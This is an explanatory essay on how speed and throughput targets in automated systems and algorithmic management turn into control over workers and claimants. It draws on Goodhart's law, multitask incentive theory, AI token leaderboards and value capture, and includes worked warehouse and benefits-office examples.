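# Speed and throughput targets in automated systems: how they become instruments of control, and the safeguards for human judgment

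## Metrics, automated decisions and the people around them

Speed targets set how fast work should go, and throughput targets set how many items or cases a person, office or machine should finish in a given time. Factory owners have used them for more than a century. Software now does much of the counting, and in some workplaces it also assigns tasks, scores workers and recommends whom to reward or discipline. Public agencies use similar software on claims and applications, where it affects patients, benefit claimants or taxpayers rather than staff.

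Organizations have good reasons to set such targets. A claimant who waits six months for a decision may lose their home, and a manager who keeps no figures may not notice the queue. But people have long disputed the targets, and much of the dispute is over how managers use the figures.

### Terms

A *metric* is a number that someone records to describe how a person, office or system performs, such as the average length of a telephone operator's calls. A *target* is a level of a metric that someone in charge expects a person, office or system to reach. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), a study of computer monitoring for the US Congress, describes a national travel firm that wanted each agent to complete 50 transactions a week. Head office arrived at this target by dividing the revenue it hoped for from each branch by the average revenue per transaction.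 The target was far above anything the agents had managed before.

A target becomes a *quota* when workers can be penalized for missing it, which is how California's law on warehouse work uses the word. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)* gives 200 packages an hour as an example, and lists a bad performance review, a cut in pay or hours, and dismissal among the possible penalties. If workers must clear every package from a conveyor belt, the speed of the belt is a quota even if no figure is written down.

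*Throughput* is the number of items, tasks or cases completed in a given time, such as 400 claims a week at a benefits office. It differs from how quickly any one case is handled. An office can raise its throughput by hiring more staff, without anyone working faster, and an office with high throughput can still keep each claimant waiting for months if the queue is long enough.

Many of these numbers are *proxies*, metrics that stand in for a goal that is harder to measure. An agency that wants correct decisions may count closed files instead, because it can count them every evening but may learn only years later which decisions were wrong.

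An *automated decision system* is software that makes a decision about a person, or gives a score or recommendation that someone else uses to make one. An example is a program that marks a benefit claim as possible fraud and sends it to an investigator, whether the program uses a short list of rules or a statistical model of past cases. *Algorithmic management* is the use of software, with or without AI, to do all or part of what managers do: assign, monitor, evaluate, reward and discipline. A ride-hailing app does this when it picks the driver for each trip and keeps a running score of how that driver performs. Software that issues a warning to an employee fits both definitions, but the fraud program fits only the first because claimants don't work for the benefits office.

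*Human oversight* is any arrangement in which people monitor an automated system and can correct or stop it. For example, an official might reread a weekly sample of a program's refusals, with the power to reverse them. *Human review* is narrower and means that one person examines one automated decision and has the power to change it, though the law has its own tests for what counts. A clerk who sees every output but cannot change any of them provides neither, because both require the power to intervene.

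### Three places where a speed metric acts

A speed metric in an automated system can be part of the software's objective, or it can be used to score the people the software directs or the staff who check its outputs. Its effects and the people who could change it depend on where it is used.

Developers build many programs to maximize or minimize some quantity, such as customers' waiting time in a dispatch program. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015), in *Working with Machines*, studied how drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft experienced this. Uber said publicly that each request went to the closest driver, who had 15 seconds to accept it, but the researchers learned that other factors, such as how long a driver had been logged in, could also affect the assignment. One driver explained that the app's map was zoomed in so closely on the pick-up point that drivers unfamiliar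 with the area could hardly tell in the seconds allowed whether the trip was worth taking. The design for quick matching had reduced the time drivers had to judge a trip, even before any score was involved.

The companies also tracked each driver's acceptance rate (rides accepted divided by requests received) and star rating from passengers. Drivers with low scores risked a review or the loss of their account. The acceptance rate helped keep the service fast without measuring speed itself, because every request a driver let lapse kept a passenger waiting. At night, some women declined male passengers who had no photograph, for their own safety, and this lowered their rate as much as any other refusal. Lee and colleagues found that drivers who wrote to the company to explain such cases often heard nothing back.

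Pressure on the people who check a system's outputs is easier to overlook, because those people seem to be the safeguard. In the 1980s, the US Department of Labor's workers' compensation office kept statistics on its claims examiners that, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, included the number of claims decided and the time from receipt to decision. Those examiners decided each claim themselves. If a program recommended decisions and the office kept the same statistics, an examiner who agreed could close the file at once, while one who disagreed would have to read the evidence and probably write down a reason. Examiners would then score better by *rubber-stamping*, that is, approving outputs without examining them. How often reviewers give in to that pressure has to be measured, and it may differ between a hospital and a claims office.

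A metric can also move from one of these places to another without anyone planning it. A bank in the American Midwest installed a device that logged the time, duration and user of every database inquiry, to check that its computers responded quickly enough. Managers received the itemised reports and began using them to plan shifts, justify new posts and time individual employees. By the time the Office of Technology Assessment interviewed the bank, at least some departments were using the reports to monitor their staff.

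### Items per hour in a warehouse

In an imaginary warehouse, pickers fetch goods from the shelves and scan each item. The scanner records who picked what and when. Pickers across the site average 90 items an hour. One of them picks 600 in an eight-hour shift, or 75 an hour.

The planner needs to know how many people to call in tomorrow. If customers have ordered 36,000 items and pickers average 90 an hour each, the work will take 400 hours, or 50 eight-hour shifts. The planner doesn't need to know any individual's rate, because fast and slow pickers cancel out in the average. If the forecast is wrong, the warehouse pays some overtime or has a quiet afternoon. The planner also wants the average to include ordinary stoppages, because tomorrow will have them too.

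A supervisor who wants to coach the slower picker uses the same records differently. The supervisor is now comparing a named person's rate with another figure, but cannot tell from the rate why 75 is lower than 90, and so asks the picker. A conveyor breakdown may have left the picker idle for 80 minutes, in which case the rate during the remaining six hours and forty minutes was exactly 90. Or the picker may be taking a roundabout route through the aisles and could learn a better one. The stoppage belonged in the planner's average, but the supervisor has to exclude it to avoid correcting a fault that the picker does not have. At this stage, a mistake leads only to an unnecessary conversation.

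Suppose the firm now sets a quota of 90, with a warning for each week below it and dismissal after the third. The scanner records the same data as before, but the 75 is now grounds for dismissal. A broken conveyor, a run of heavy goods or half an hour spent helping a new colleague counts against the picker because the figure leaves it out. If software sends the warnings, the warehouse also has an automated decision system, and it matters whether anyone with the power to withdraw a warning looks at the circumstances first.

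Firms can make speed measures fairer, up to a point, by giving each type of task its own standard time. The Office of Technology Assessment describes office systems that did this and compared the hours "earned" with the hours worked. A clerk who finished 48 claims with a standard of ten minutes each had earned eight hours, which on an eight-hour day was a score of 100 per cent. In the warehouse, a target of 90 items an hour allows 40 seconds an item, so the picker who handled 600 items in an eight-hour shift appears slow. But if half of those items were heavy goods with a standard of 56 seconds, the picker earned eight hours and met the standard. The correction depends on someone timing the heavy goods properly, and timing them again when the shelves move.

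The warehouse is an illustration, but the same divergence appeared in real offices. Alan Westin, who surveyed employers for the Office of Technology Assessment, described two opposite models of electronic monitoring, one in which an individual shortfall led to training or a group discussion and one in which it led to discipline. He found no pure case of the first and a few of the second, and about two-thirds of the organisations leaned towards a milder version of the disciplinary model. That proportion is a rough guide at best, because it covers only organisations that agreed to interviews.

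### From the stopwatch to the app

The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor began timing workers systematically in the 1880s and developed a doctrine called scientific management, in which managers would study each task, fix the best method and set the time for it. *Principles of Scientific Management* (Taylor, 1911) describes a gang at the Bethlehem Steel Company whose members each loaded about 12½ tons of pig iron a day. Taylor calculated that a first-class man could load 47 tons. A labourer whom the book calls Schmidt then did so, lifting and resting on the orders of a man with a watch, and his pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85 a day. Taylor wrote that only about one man in eight in the gang could have kept up, and he acknowledged in a footnote that many people doubted the tonnage. A less famous case in the book more closely resembles warehouse management. In a factory that made steel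 balls for bicycle bearings, managers counted each inspector's output as often as once an hour, sent a teacher to anyone who fell behind, and dismissed those who stayed slow or careless. Before pressing for speed, the managers had a second group re-inspect the work, and slipped in batches with a known number of defects to test that second group.

Machinery could also set the pace of work without anyone timing the workers. On Ford's assembly line the conveyor governed how fast each worker moved, and in 1913 the company's labour turnover reached 380 per cent, or nearly four departures a year for every job. Computers later combined pacing with counting. Telephone systems timed each directory-assistance call and sent the operator the next one as soon as the line was free. *Privacy, Monitoring, and New Technology*, from a 1988 volume of labour arbitrators' proceedings, calls this kind of monitoring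 "a permanent time study". Ride-hailing apps also took over assigning work and much of the evaluation of workers, and a handful of managers in a city could oversee thousands of drivers whom they seldom met. In 2015 Lee and colleagues named this arrangement algorithmic management, by which they meant software that takes on managerial functions, together with the company rules and practices that support it. Their small study drew on interviews with 21 drivers, 19 of them part-time, and 12 passengers, along with posts from drivers' forums and company material. Most of the drivers were content with how much control they had over assignments, and valued being able to choose their hours.

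The Office of Technology Assessment found that some monitored office workers trusted the computer's figures to keep their supervisors objective, while others felt that they worked in an electronic sweatshop, though both groups were describing much the same technology. When do such figures stop helping people, and which safeguards preserve human judgment?

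## Why a speed target displaces the goal it stands for

A benefits office that counts closed claims instead of correct decisions gets its figures at almost no cost, because its case software records when a clerk opens and closes each claim. Managers can use the count to compare clerks, teams and regions, and can easily convert it into a cost per claim. If ten clerks each earn $1,500 a week and together close 400 claims in that week, each claim costs the office $37.50. If they close 500, the cost falls to $30. The budget has no matching line for wrong refusals, because claimants bear most of that cost.

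Employers of highly paid specialists also use activity counts. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to Amazon's software engineers, Terkowitz (2026) wrote that measuring long-term outcomes is best, but that they arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends. Amazon had therefore sometimes counted code changes and reviews instead, or measured how much its engineers used AI tools.

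### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), which began as a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney. Central banks had seen a steady relationship between the quantity of money and the rest of the economy, and had tried to set policy by it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Goodhart's law as saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes a 1985 comparison of developed economies, which found that in each country the measure of money that the authorities targeted behaved differently from the measures they didn't target.

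*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied social programmes, with noticing the problem before Goodhart did. Campbell's law is that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of Campbell's examples, managers at an employment office rated staff by the number of cases they handled, and the interviews became quick and ineffective. When managers rated staff by the number of people placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place.

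The most familiar wording of this idea, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities. Strathern argued that the growing system of inspection was endangering the academic life it was supposed to check.

These statements make different claims, though people often treat them as one law. Suppose the benefits offices that close claims within ten days have also had the fewest complaints, and the agency now makes ten days a target. If every office meets the target but complaints stay the same, the link between speed and complaints has collapsed as Goodhart described, possibly without any dishonesty. Campbell's law covers damage to the figure, as when clerks close a claim on the ninth day and reopen it as a new one, and damage to the work, as when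 they refuse unclear claims that they would once have investigated. Strathern's sentence concerns what the agency can still learn from closing times, whatever caused the problem. It is also the most absolute of the three. Goodhart described a tendency and Campbell a matter of degree, but Strathern's word "ceases" does not allow for a target that makes a measure only slightly worse.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

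Manheim and Garrabrant call it a "Goodhart effect" whenever optimising a proxy destroys its statistical relationship with the goal. They distinguish four mechanisms, whose general definitions apply readily to speed.

*Regressional* failure occurs because a proxy usually equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors. For example, a call centre that wants to promote consistently quick operators might rank them by one week's calls per hour. If half of that week's variation reflects lasting ability and half reflects who happened to get easy calls, an operator who scored six calls above the average will probably be about three above it in the long run. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is fairly mild, because the ranking still favours the better operators. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper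 on the theory of rational agents, treats it as apparently the easiest kind to overcome, because a manager who knows how noisy the figure is can discount it.

*Extremal* failure occurs when pressure pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. Among claims examiners who read between four and eight files an hour, the quicker ones may also make fewer mistakes, because they have more experience. A manager who concludes that faster is better and demands 20 files an hour leaves three minutes for each, and the examiners begin to guess. Nothing in the earlier records showed that this would happen. Sometimes the manager has assumed that a curved relationship was linear. In other cases the work changes at some threshold, for example when examiners stop reading the files.

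In *causal* failure, the person in charge acts on the number in a way that cuts its connection with the goal. A software firm may notice that short helpline calls go with satisfied customers, because clear manuals leave customers with only simple questions, which are quick to answer. If the firm then programs the telephone system to end every call after six minutes, calls get shorter but the manuals are no clearer. The firm had its statistics right and nobody cheated. Rewriting the manuals would have helped customers, but it would also have made call length less informative, since the remaining differences between calls would have had other causes.

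*Adversarial* failure requires someone else with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and some people began to breed them. A repair technician whose pay depends on how many jobs they complete can similarly log one visit as three. People can also exploit a metric without being offered a reward for it. A supplier who knows that an agency will buy the fastest claims program can tune its product to the agency's test files. An honest workforce would prevent the padded log, but it would not have prevented the failures involving the helpline or the examiners.

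### Dividing effort between speed and care

A worker who never falsifies a record may still respond to a speed reward by taking less care. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account. In its model, an employer can measure only some parts of a worker's job. The worker decides how much effort to put into each part, bears the personal burden of that effort, and receives a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. Earlier models mostly dealt with a single task, where the employer had to balance the extra effort a reward brings against the risk to a worker whose pay depends partly on luck. With several tasks, the reward also affects how the worker divides attention among them. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the case for rewarding one task weakens as performance in competing tasks becomes harder to measure.

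One of their examples is home remodelling contracts, which seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. Commercial building contracts often do. Suppose that a homeowner can measure punctuality but not attention to detail, and that the job is worthless if the contractor pays no attention to detail. Suppose also that the contractor enjoys working up to a point, and so will work some hours for a flat fee and divide them as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner then offers any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor will put all their effort into finishing on time, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price. Commercial buyers can use a bonus because their projects are more standardised, which lets them specify and monitor quality.

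The mechanism is easy to follow in a small numerical case. A worker chooses an amount of speed *s* and an amount of care *c*, neither of them below zero, to maximise

b·s + 2c − (s + c)²/2

Here *b* is the reward for each unit of measured speed, and 2 is the worker's own satisfaction from each unit of care. The last term is the burden of effort, which grows faster as total effort increases.

If a worker's plan includes some care, shifting a small amount of effort from care to speed leaves total effort, and therefore its cost, unchanged. For each unit shifted, the worker gains *b* and loses 2. If *b* is greater than 2, every shift leaves the worker better off, so the worker continues until no care is left. The worker then maximises b·s − s²/2, which gives *s* = *b*. If *b* is less than 2, the worker gains by shifting effort from speed to care instead, and chooses two units of care and no speed.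 If *b* equals 2, the worker is indifferent between speed and care and might as well follow instructions.

The worker switches abruptly from care to speed. With a reward of 1.9, the worker supplies two units of care, and with a reward of 2.1, the worker supplies 2.1 units of speed and no care. An employer who sees only the measured part of the job will think the small raise was a great success, although total effort has grown by only 0.1.

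This result assumes that speed and care are perfect substitutes, so the worker's cost depends only on their sum. A more general cost is s²/2 + c²/2 + k·s·c, where *k* measures how much the two efforts interfere with each other. Setting *k* to 1 gives the original case. At 0 the efforts do not interfere, and when *k* is negative each makes the other easier. When *k* is between −1 and 1 and the worker supplies some of both, care equals (2 − k·b)/(1 − k²). The table shows how much care the worker chooses.

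| Reward for speed (*b*) | Perfect substitutes (*k* = 1) | Partial substitutes (*k* = ½) | Independent (*k* = 0) | Complements (*k* = −½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.33 |
| 2 | anything from 0 to 2 | 1.33 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 2 | 4.67 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5.33 |

When effort on speed and effort on care are partial substitutes, rewarding speed gradually reduces care. When they are complements, rewarding speed increases care, which is why Holmstrom and Milgrom found a stronger case for rewarding the measured task. A picker who keeps an orderly trolley may be both faster and more accurate, while an examiner who saves time by skipping the medical evidence gives up care for speed. Many jobs contain some of each, so the model alone cannot show how much a particular target will reduce care. It also leaves out injury and stress.

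Care may survive for other reasons. A conscientious examiner probably values the first reading of a file more than the fourth, and may keep the first even when the reward for speed is high. Employers can check quality separately. Holmstrom and Milgrom observed that piece rates are relatively rare in manufacturing and often come with careful quality control, as they did in Taylor's ball-bearing factory. Employers can also give the measurable tasks to one person under strong incentives and the rest to another for a fixed wage.

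The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cited fits their theory but does not test it directly. In the electronics industry, for instance, the difficulty of measuring each person's sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives. One would expect this from the model, though firms may have had other reasons for the same choice.

### Ranking staff by AI tokens

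AI companies measure the use of their models in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. In 2026 several technology companies ranked employees internally by the number of tokens they consumed, and people began to call the pursuit of a high count "tokenmaxxing". A token count measures what goes into the work rather than how quickly it gets done. Like throughput, though, it is attractive partly because software records it automatically and anyone can use it to compare any two employees. Unlike a closed claim, each extra token adds to the employer's bill.

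At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 workers. Fortune (2026) reported that their combined usage passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The leaderboard came down after press coverage, but Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, defended the thinking behind it, saying that the company's best engineer was spending the equivalent of a salary on tokens and had become five to ten times as productive. Even if he is right, an average engineer who spent as much might not gain as much.

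Amazon's Kirorank leaderboard scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that some employees climbed the ranking by setting AI agents to work on unnecessary tasks, using computing capacity that Amazon had to pay for. This is a case of adversarial failure, because the employees raised the count in a way that had nothing to do with useful software. Amazon closed the leaderboard in May, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). HR Brew quotes a message to staff from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president: "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI".

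Amazon described Kirorank as a trial dashboard that it had never formally approved. But several employees told the *Financial Times* that they worried managers were watching the figures, and one spoke of "so much pressure" to use the tools. A visible ranking and the suspicion that managers were watching it were enough to make the metric work as a target, even without an announced quota.

Amazon kept such metrics. In the October memo, Terkowitz called them "deeply flawed" and warned that treating them as targets could raise costs and make software needlessly complicated. But Terkowitz wrote that AI usage correlates well with the results that matter, and that engineers may properly consider it, with care, when they think about their careers. Terkowitz advised managers to look at the tenth of users who used AI least to learn why it was not helping them, and at the tenth who used it most to see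 whether their output had grown to match. Under the memo, engineers whose work does not benefit from AI should document why, a result Terkowitz called "a finding, not a failing". Tilo adds that Amazon wants more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week, and that it is unclear from the memo whether the metrics count in formal performance reviews.

This position is more coherent than it may sound, since a flawed proxy can still correlate with the goal. But Goodhart expected such correlations to break down under pressure, and the guidance creates that pressure by tying the metric to people's careers. Terkowitz said the correlation existed partly because people who were not adopting AI or "increasing output metrics" were falling behind. That reasoning would be circular if managers used the same metrics to judge who was falling behind. Checking the heaviest users is sensible because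 wasteful use is likely to show up there first. But the check works only if managers can judge output independently, and Terkowitz had explained why that is hard.

Executives disagreed about heavy spending on tokens. *Tokenmaxxing Didn't Die. It Mutated* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Farhan Thawar, head of engineering at the online-shop company Shopify, who worried little about the cost because tokens helped people learn faster. The chief executive of the communications company Twilio expected people to remember tokenmaxxing as "completely reckless". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI models run on, supported the spending most strongly. Tom's Hardware reports his remark that it would be alarming if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. But Shopify's chief executive, Toby Lütke, complained of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that colleagues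 have to spend time reviewing. These raise the sender's token count, but the ranking doesn't include the time reviewers lose.

### When a proxy holds up

If the numbers were removed, managers would still make the judgments they now base on them. A supervisor with no output records still decides who gets the good shifts, and can favour friends without anyone being able to prove it. Some office workers interviewed by the Office of Technology Assessment valued computer monitoring for this reason. Neglect is also hard to see without figures. Staff in a benefits office may not realise that claims from one district wait three months longer than the rest until somebody compiles the waiting times. Manheim, who studies how metrics fail, still considers them useful for measuring systems and motivating people, and objects to applying them naively.

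How well a metric works as a target depends partly on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a metric *M* as the sum of the goal *G* and an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, in which huge errors are extremely rare, Goodhart's law is very weak, and choosing higher values of *M* still tends to bring higher values of *G*, though by less than the figures suggest. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large errors are more common than very large successes, and the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Suppose that most clerks close between 30 and 50 files a day, but a faulty transfer of old records occasionally credits someone with 3,000. The highest counts will then come from faulty transfers.

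A speed measure is therefore safer where extreme scores are rare and the target stays within a range that people have already reached while doing the work well. The travel firm that set its agents a target far beyond their past work had no evidence of how such a pace would affect the service. A speed measure is also safer where the easiest way to improve the figure is to do the job better. Ambulance response time is a fairly good measure in this respect, because arriving sooner is much of what the patient needs, although a service could still cheat by starting the clock late. The time taken to close a benefit claim is a worse measure, because a clerk can close a claim by refusing it. Unless speed and care go together in a job, someone also has to check the parts of the work that the speed measure doesn't cover. Setting several goals at once is one way to try to do this, but it creates other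 difficulties.

Finally, the people being measured should have little reason to distort the figure. Whether they do depends on how managers use it. The warehouse planner could rely on an average of 90 items an hour partly because no picker lost anything by falling below it. Once the firm makes 90 a quota, pickers have a reason to leave heavy goods for someone else and to stop helping new colleagues. The planner's forecasts may then get worse too, because they use the same records.

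## When measuring people becomes controlling them

The quota of 90 items an hour and the planner's forecast used the same scanner records, but only the quota could get a picker fired. Most people would say the quota controls the pickers and the forecast does not. Explaining why requires care, because engineers, managers and philosophers mean different things by "control".

### What control means

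An old sense of the word "control" comes from record-keeping. Beniger (1986) traced it to a medieval Latin verb for comparing something "against the rolls", the cylinders of paper that served as official records. In control theory, the comparison also leads to action. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference on the study of self-regulating systems, a controller compares the current state with a goal and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The warehouse planner does this by comparing tomorrow's orders with the available hours and changing the number of shifts, while the supervisor compares the picker's 75 items with the target of 90 and tries to change the picker's behavior.

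Many researchers who study control over people at work start from the economist Richard Edwards, who divided it into three parts in 1979. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of research on workplace software, describes them. *Direction* specifies what people must do, in what order, by when and how accurately. *Evaluation* reviews their work to correct mistakes, assess performance and identify those who fall short. *Discipline* punishes and rewards people so that they comply.

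By this standard, almost every employer controls almost every employee. A bakery that sets the opening time, checks the bread and pays wages meets all three conditions. People who complain of being controlled by a number usually mean something narrower, which is also more useful here. A system *controls* people when it directs or evaluates them by a metric, attaches rewards or penalties to the result, and leaves them no effective say. They have an effective say if they can help set the metric, refuse it without great loss, or appeal to someone who can change the outcome. The "system" is the software together with the rules and staff that act on its output. Control is a matter of degree, because the loss from refusing can be larger or smaller.

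### Six mechanisms

Kellogg and colleagues found that employers use algorithms in two ways for each of Edwards's three parts of control. They direct workers by *recommending* and *restricting*. Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, used machine learning to recommend which messages to answer first. The word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency help. Moving messages with such words up the queue helped cut the wait for high-risk texters from 120 seconds to 39. Restricting means showing people only certain information or allowing only certain actions. To put patients waiting for prescriptions first, one hospital restricted, from moment to moment, the requests its pharmacy assistants' robots could make to load new stock. The patients benefited, but the assistants' work became more intense.

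Automated systems evaluate workers by *recording* what they do and *rating* them. In one large warehouse, handheld scanners recorded whether workers were late and whether they searched the wrong bin. Software turned these records into a score and alerted a manager if a worker's score was consistently low. Ratings often also draw on customers' opinions or predict how someone will perform. Care.com, a website where families find carers, gave a "CarePros" label to carers who kept a high star rating and answered 75 per cent of messages within 24 hours, and displayed their profiles more prominently.

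Employers discipline workers by *replacing* and *rewarding* them. Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, closed the accounts of freelancers who regularly submitted proposals but won no projects. Another employer rewarded its sales staff through a basketball game in which promising leads counted as layups and cold calls as jump shots. Screens around the office showed the game's progress. The six mechanisms overlap. For example, the Care.com label is a rating, but it also rewards quick replies with more visibility and probably more work.

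Assembly lines and personnel rules already did much of this, but Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms record more, respond faster, connect more parties and let workers see less of how they work. Their review collects documented cases, many from online platforms, so it is better evidence of what employers can do with software than of how often they do it. In one case, tighter management of throughput helped workers. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, people competed for small online tasks and had to be constantly on call. CloudFactory, which offered similar work, regulated how much each worker took on, which reduced the competition and let people choose their hours more freely.

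### The argument in four premises

The case that a measuring system has become a controlling one can be written as follows.

1. The system directs people, or ranks them, by a metric.
2. Consequences for them follow from the result.
3. They neither set the metric nor can refuse it.
4. Nobody with authority hears the reasons that the metric leaves out.

Therefore the system controls them, whatever its designers intended.

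The conclusion follows from the definition above and the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject the definition or show that a premise is false in this case.

A recommendation becomes a direction when people face consequences for ignoring it. A supplier can fairly say that its software only informs people, and that managers do any directing, if the software is a dashboard that staff can close and forget. But Kellogg and colleagues describe a telecommunications company whose software recommended customers to its salespeople without letting them see why. The salespeople, who worked on commission, often disagreed with the choices and followed them only for show. The company eventually fired many of the salespeople.

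**Premise 2** only separates figures that people can disregard from figures they have to plan their day around. Consequences alone don't make a measurement controlling, because every job has consequences and some are welcome. A person who works hard, for example, may want the firm to notice. Rewards can also make people plan their day around a figure, just as penalties can. A carer who answers messages slowly gets no warning from Care.com, but may lose work if families see other carers first.

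**Premise 3.** Some philosophers think the ability to quit does a great deal to protect workers from their employers' control. *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* summarises the political theorist Robert Taylor's argument that workers in a competitive labour market can leave an exploitative employer with little loss, so no employer can impose its will on them. On this view, an employer that set a cruel quota would lose its staff to one that did not.

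How well this works depends on the cost of leaving. Suppose a picker earns $800 a week and would need five weeks to find an equally good job. Leaving would cost $4,000 in lost wages, so the employer can make the job worse by almost that much before the picker would gain by leaving. For an engineer with three offers, the cost may be close to zero, which would make premise 3 false. Kellogg and colleagues found a similar divide on freelance platforms, where people with specialised skills could gain opportunities while others lost what power they had. Many of these platforms had three times as many contractors as clients. A freelancer on Upwork described ratings as "the front door to our shop", and someone who moves to another platform may have to build a new reputation. A benefit claimant is in an even weaker position because no other office will take the claim.

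Defenders of metrics may argue that a system should ignore some reasons, since a supervisor who accepts excuses can favour friends. Some evidence supports this view too. Kellogg and colleagues cite a study of online work in which clients at first discriminated against workers from poorer countries, but data on the quality of their work later helped those workers overcome the discrimination.

But a metric can be impartial and still leave out something important. Konjen (2025) argues in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* that automated evaluations miss mentoring, informal leadership and creative contributions because these are hard to measure. The paper is conceptual and does not estimate how often this happens, but the picker who spent half an hour helping a new colleague is a plausible example. A manager can also listen to a worker's explanation without accepting it. A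 warehouse could exclude logged conveyor stoppages from every worker's rate, and let a manager with the power to cancel warnings consider anything the rule does not cover. Some Uber and Lyft drivers found that a channel for explanations is of little use if nobody answers.

One can accept all four premises and still object to the words "whatever its designers intended", because control seems to need a controller. Philosophers have a similar dispute about *domination*, which roughly means being at the mercy of someone else's unchecked power. The open questions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) include who or what can dominate, and whether someone has to use their power to dominate or only has to have power with a certain structure. Many of these philosophers treat domination as a relation between agents, such as a master and a slave.

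The argument about control doesn't depend on settling that dispute. In the engineering sense, a system can have a goal that nobody has written down, because its designers built the goal into how it works. A firm might set an acceptance-rate rule to keep waiting times short, and the rule might still be removing drivers years after the managers who wrote it have left. Drivers would still adjust their behaviour to it. Good intentions may affect how much blame anyone deserves, but they don't change what happens to a driver who falls below the threshold. People at the firm are still responsible, because they keep the rule running and could stop it.

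### Hard cases

A navigation app directs drivers by a metric, usually estimated travel time. If a driver takes the coast road instead, the app calculates a new route and nothing else happens. The app therefore does not satisfy premise 2 and does not control anyone, however closely most drivers follow it. A delivery company could buy the same app, treat its estimates as the standard time for each round and cut the pay of couriers who take longer. A courier who stopped to help an injured cyclist would then lose money, even though the software had not changed. Whether the company controlled its couriers would depend on whether they could afford to leave and whether a manager would restore the pay.

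A lorry driver's fatigue alarm is harder to judge. An alarm that sounds in the cab and keeps no record is only a warning. But trucking employers have used systems that record speed, braking, lane departures and idling time, and an alarm could add its readings to those records. Uber did something like this when it used drivers' braking and acceleration to recommend when they might need a rest, and pressed them to go home when three passengers in a row reported feeling unsafe. If a dispatcher takes a driver off the road without pay after two alarms, without asking whether the driver was swerving around debris, all four premises may hold.

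Yet many people would support the rule, because a sleepy driver can kill someone. Under the definition, calling something control means that it needs a justification, and public safety may be one. It would still be better to ask about the debris. If the company also penalises late deliveries, the deadline may be a bigger problem than the alarm, because it gives a tired driver a reason to ignore the alarm.

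A hospital waiting-time target can control some people and not others. Suppose a health ministry requires emergency departments to see patients within four hours and dismisses managers who miss the target. The target measures how long patients wait, but it does not rank or penalise them, and it is meant to help them. It also measures the managers, and if the ministry refuses to consider that a flu outbreak doubled the number of arrivals, the ministry controls them in the sense defined here. If managers then give each nurse an hourly quota of patients, the nurses have the same complaint against the managers. A minister could reply that voters want shorter waits and that managers knew the terms when they accepted the job. That is a fair defence of the target, but it does not justify ignoring the outbreak.

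A fitness tracker that someone chooses to buy and wear fails premise 3, because the owner can take it off. An employer's tracker may meet the premise if the reward for using it is large enough. Kellogg and colleagues mention employers that gave workers wearable devices and rewarded exercise and sleep, which extended the employers' influence beyond working hours. Few people would feel bound by a free water bottle, but a large discount on health insurance could make refusal expensive. Even a tracker that people choose for themselves can affect them powerfully, in a way the four premises do not describe.

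### Value capture

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends, John and Shelley, who both wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily step goal. Nobody had ordered them to walk, and they had probably never decided that steps mattered more than friendship.

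The philosopher Nguyen calls this *value capture* and gives three conditions for it. First, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, their surroundings present them with an explicit version of some value, typically simplified, standardised or expressed as a number. Third, that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. *Value Capture in Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) quotes a shorter summary from an interview about Nguyen's book *The Score*, in which "the simplified version takes over".

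People can use a metric without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel healthier may set a daily step target for a few months, then ask whether it has helped and change it if it hasn't. The step count remains a proxy, which the person still judges against a fuller idea of health. Capture can also happen without any change in what people say they value. An examiner at a benefits office may sincerely say that the job is about helping claimants, yet go home pleased after closing 40 files and dissatisfied after spending the day on one difficult and deserving case. Nguyen calls this *application capture*, because the metric now determines how the person applies a value in daily decisions.

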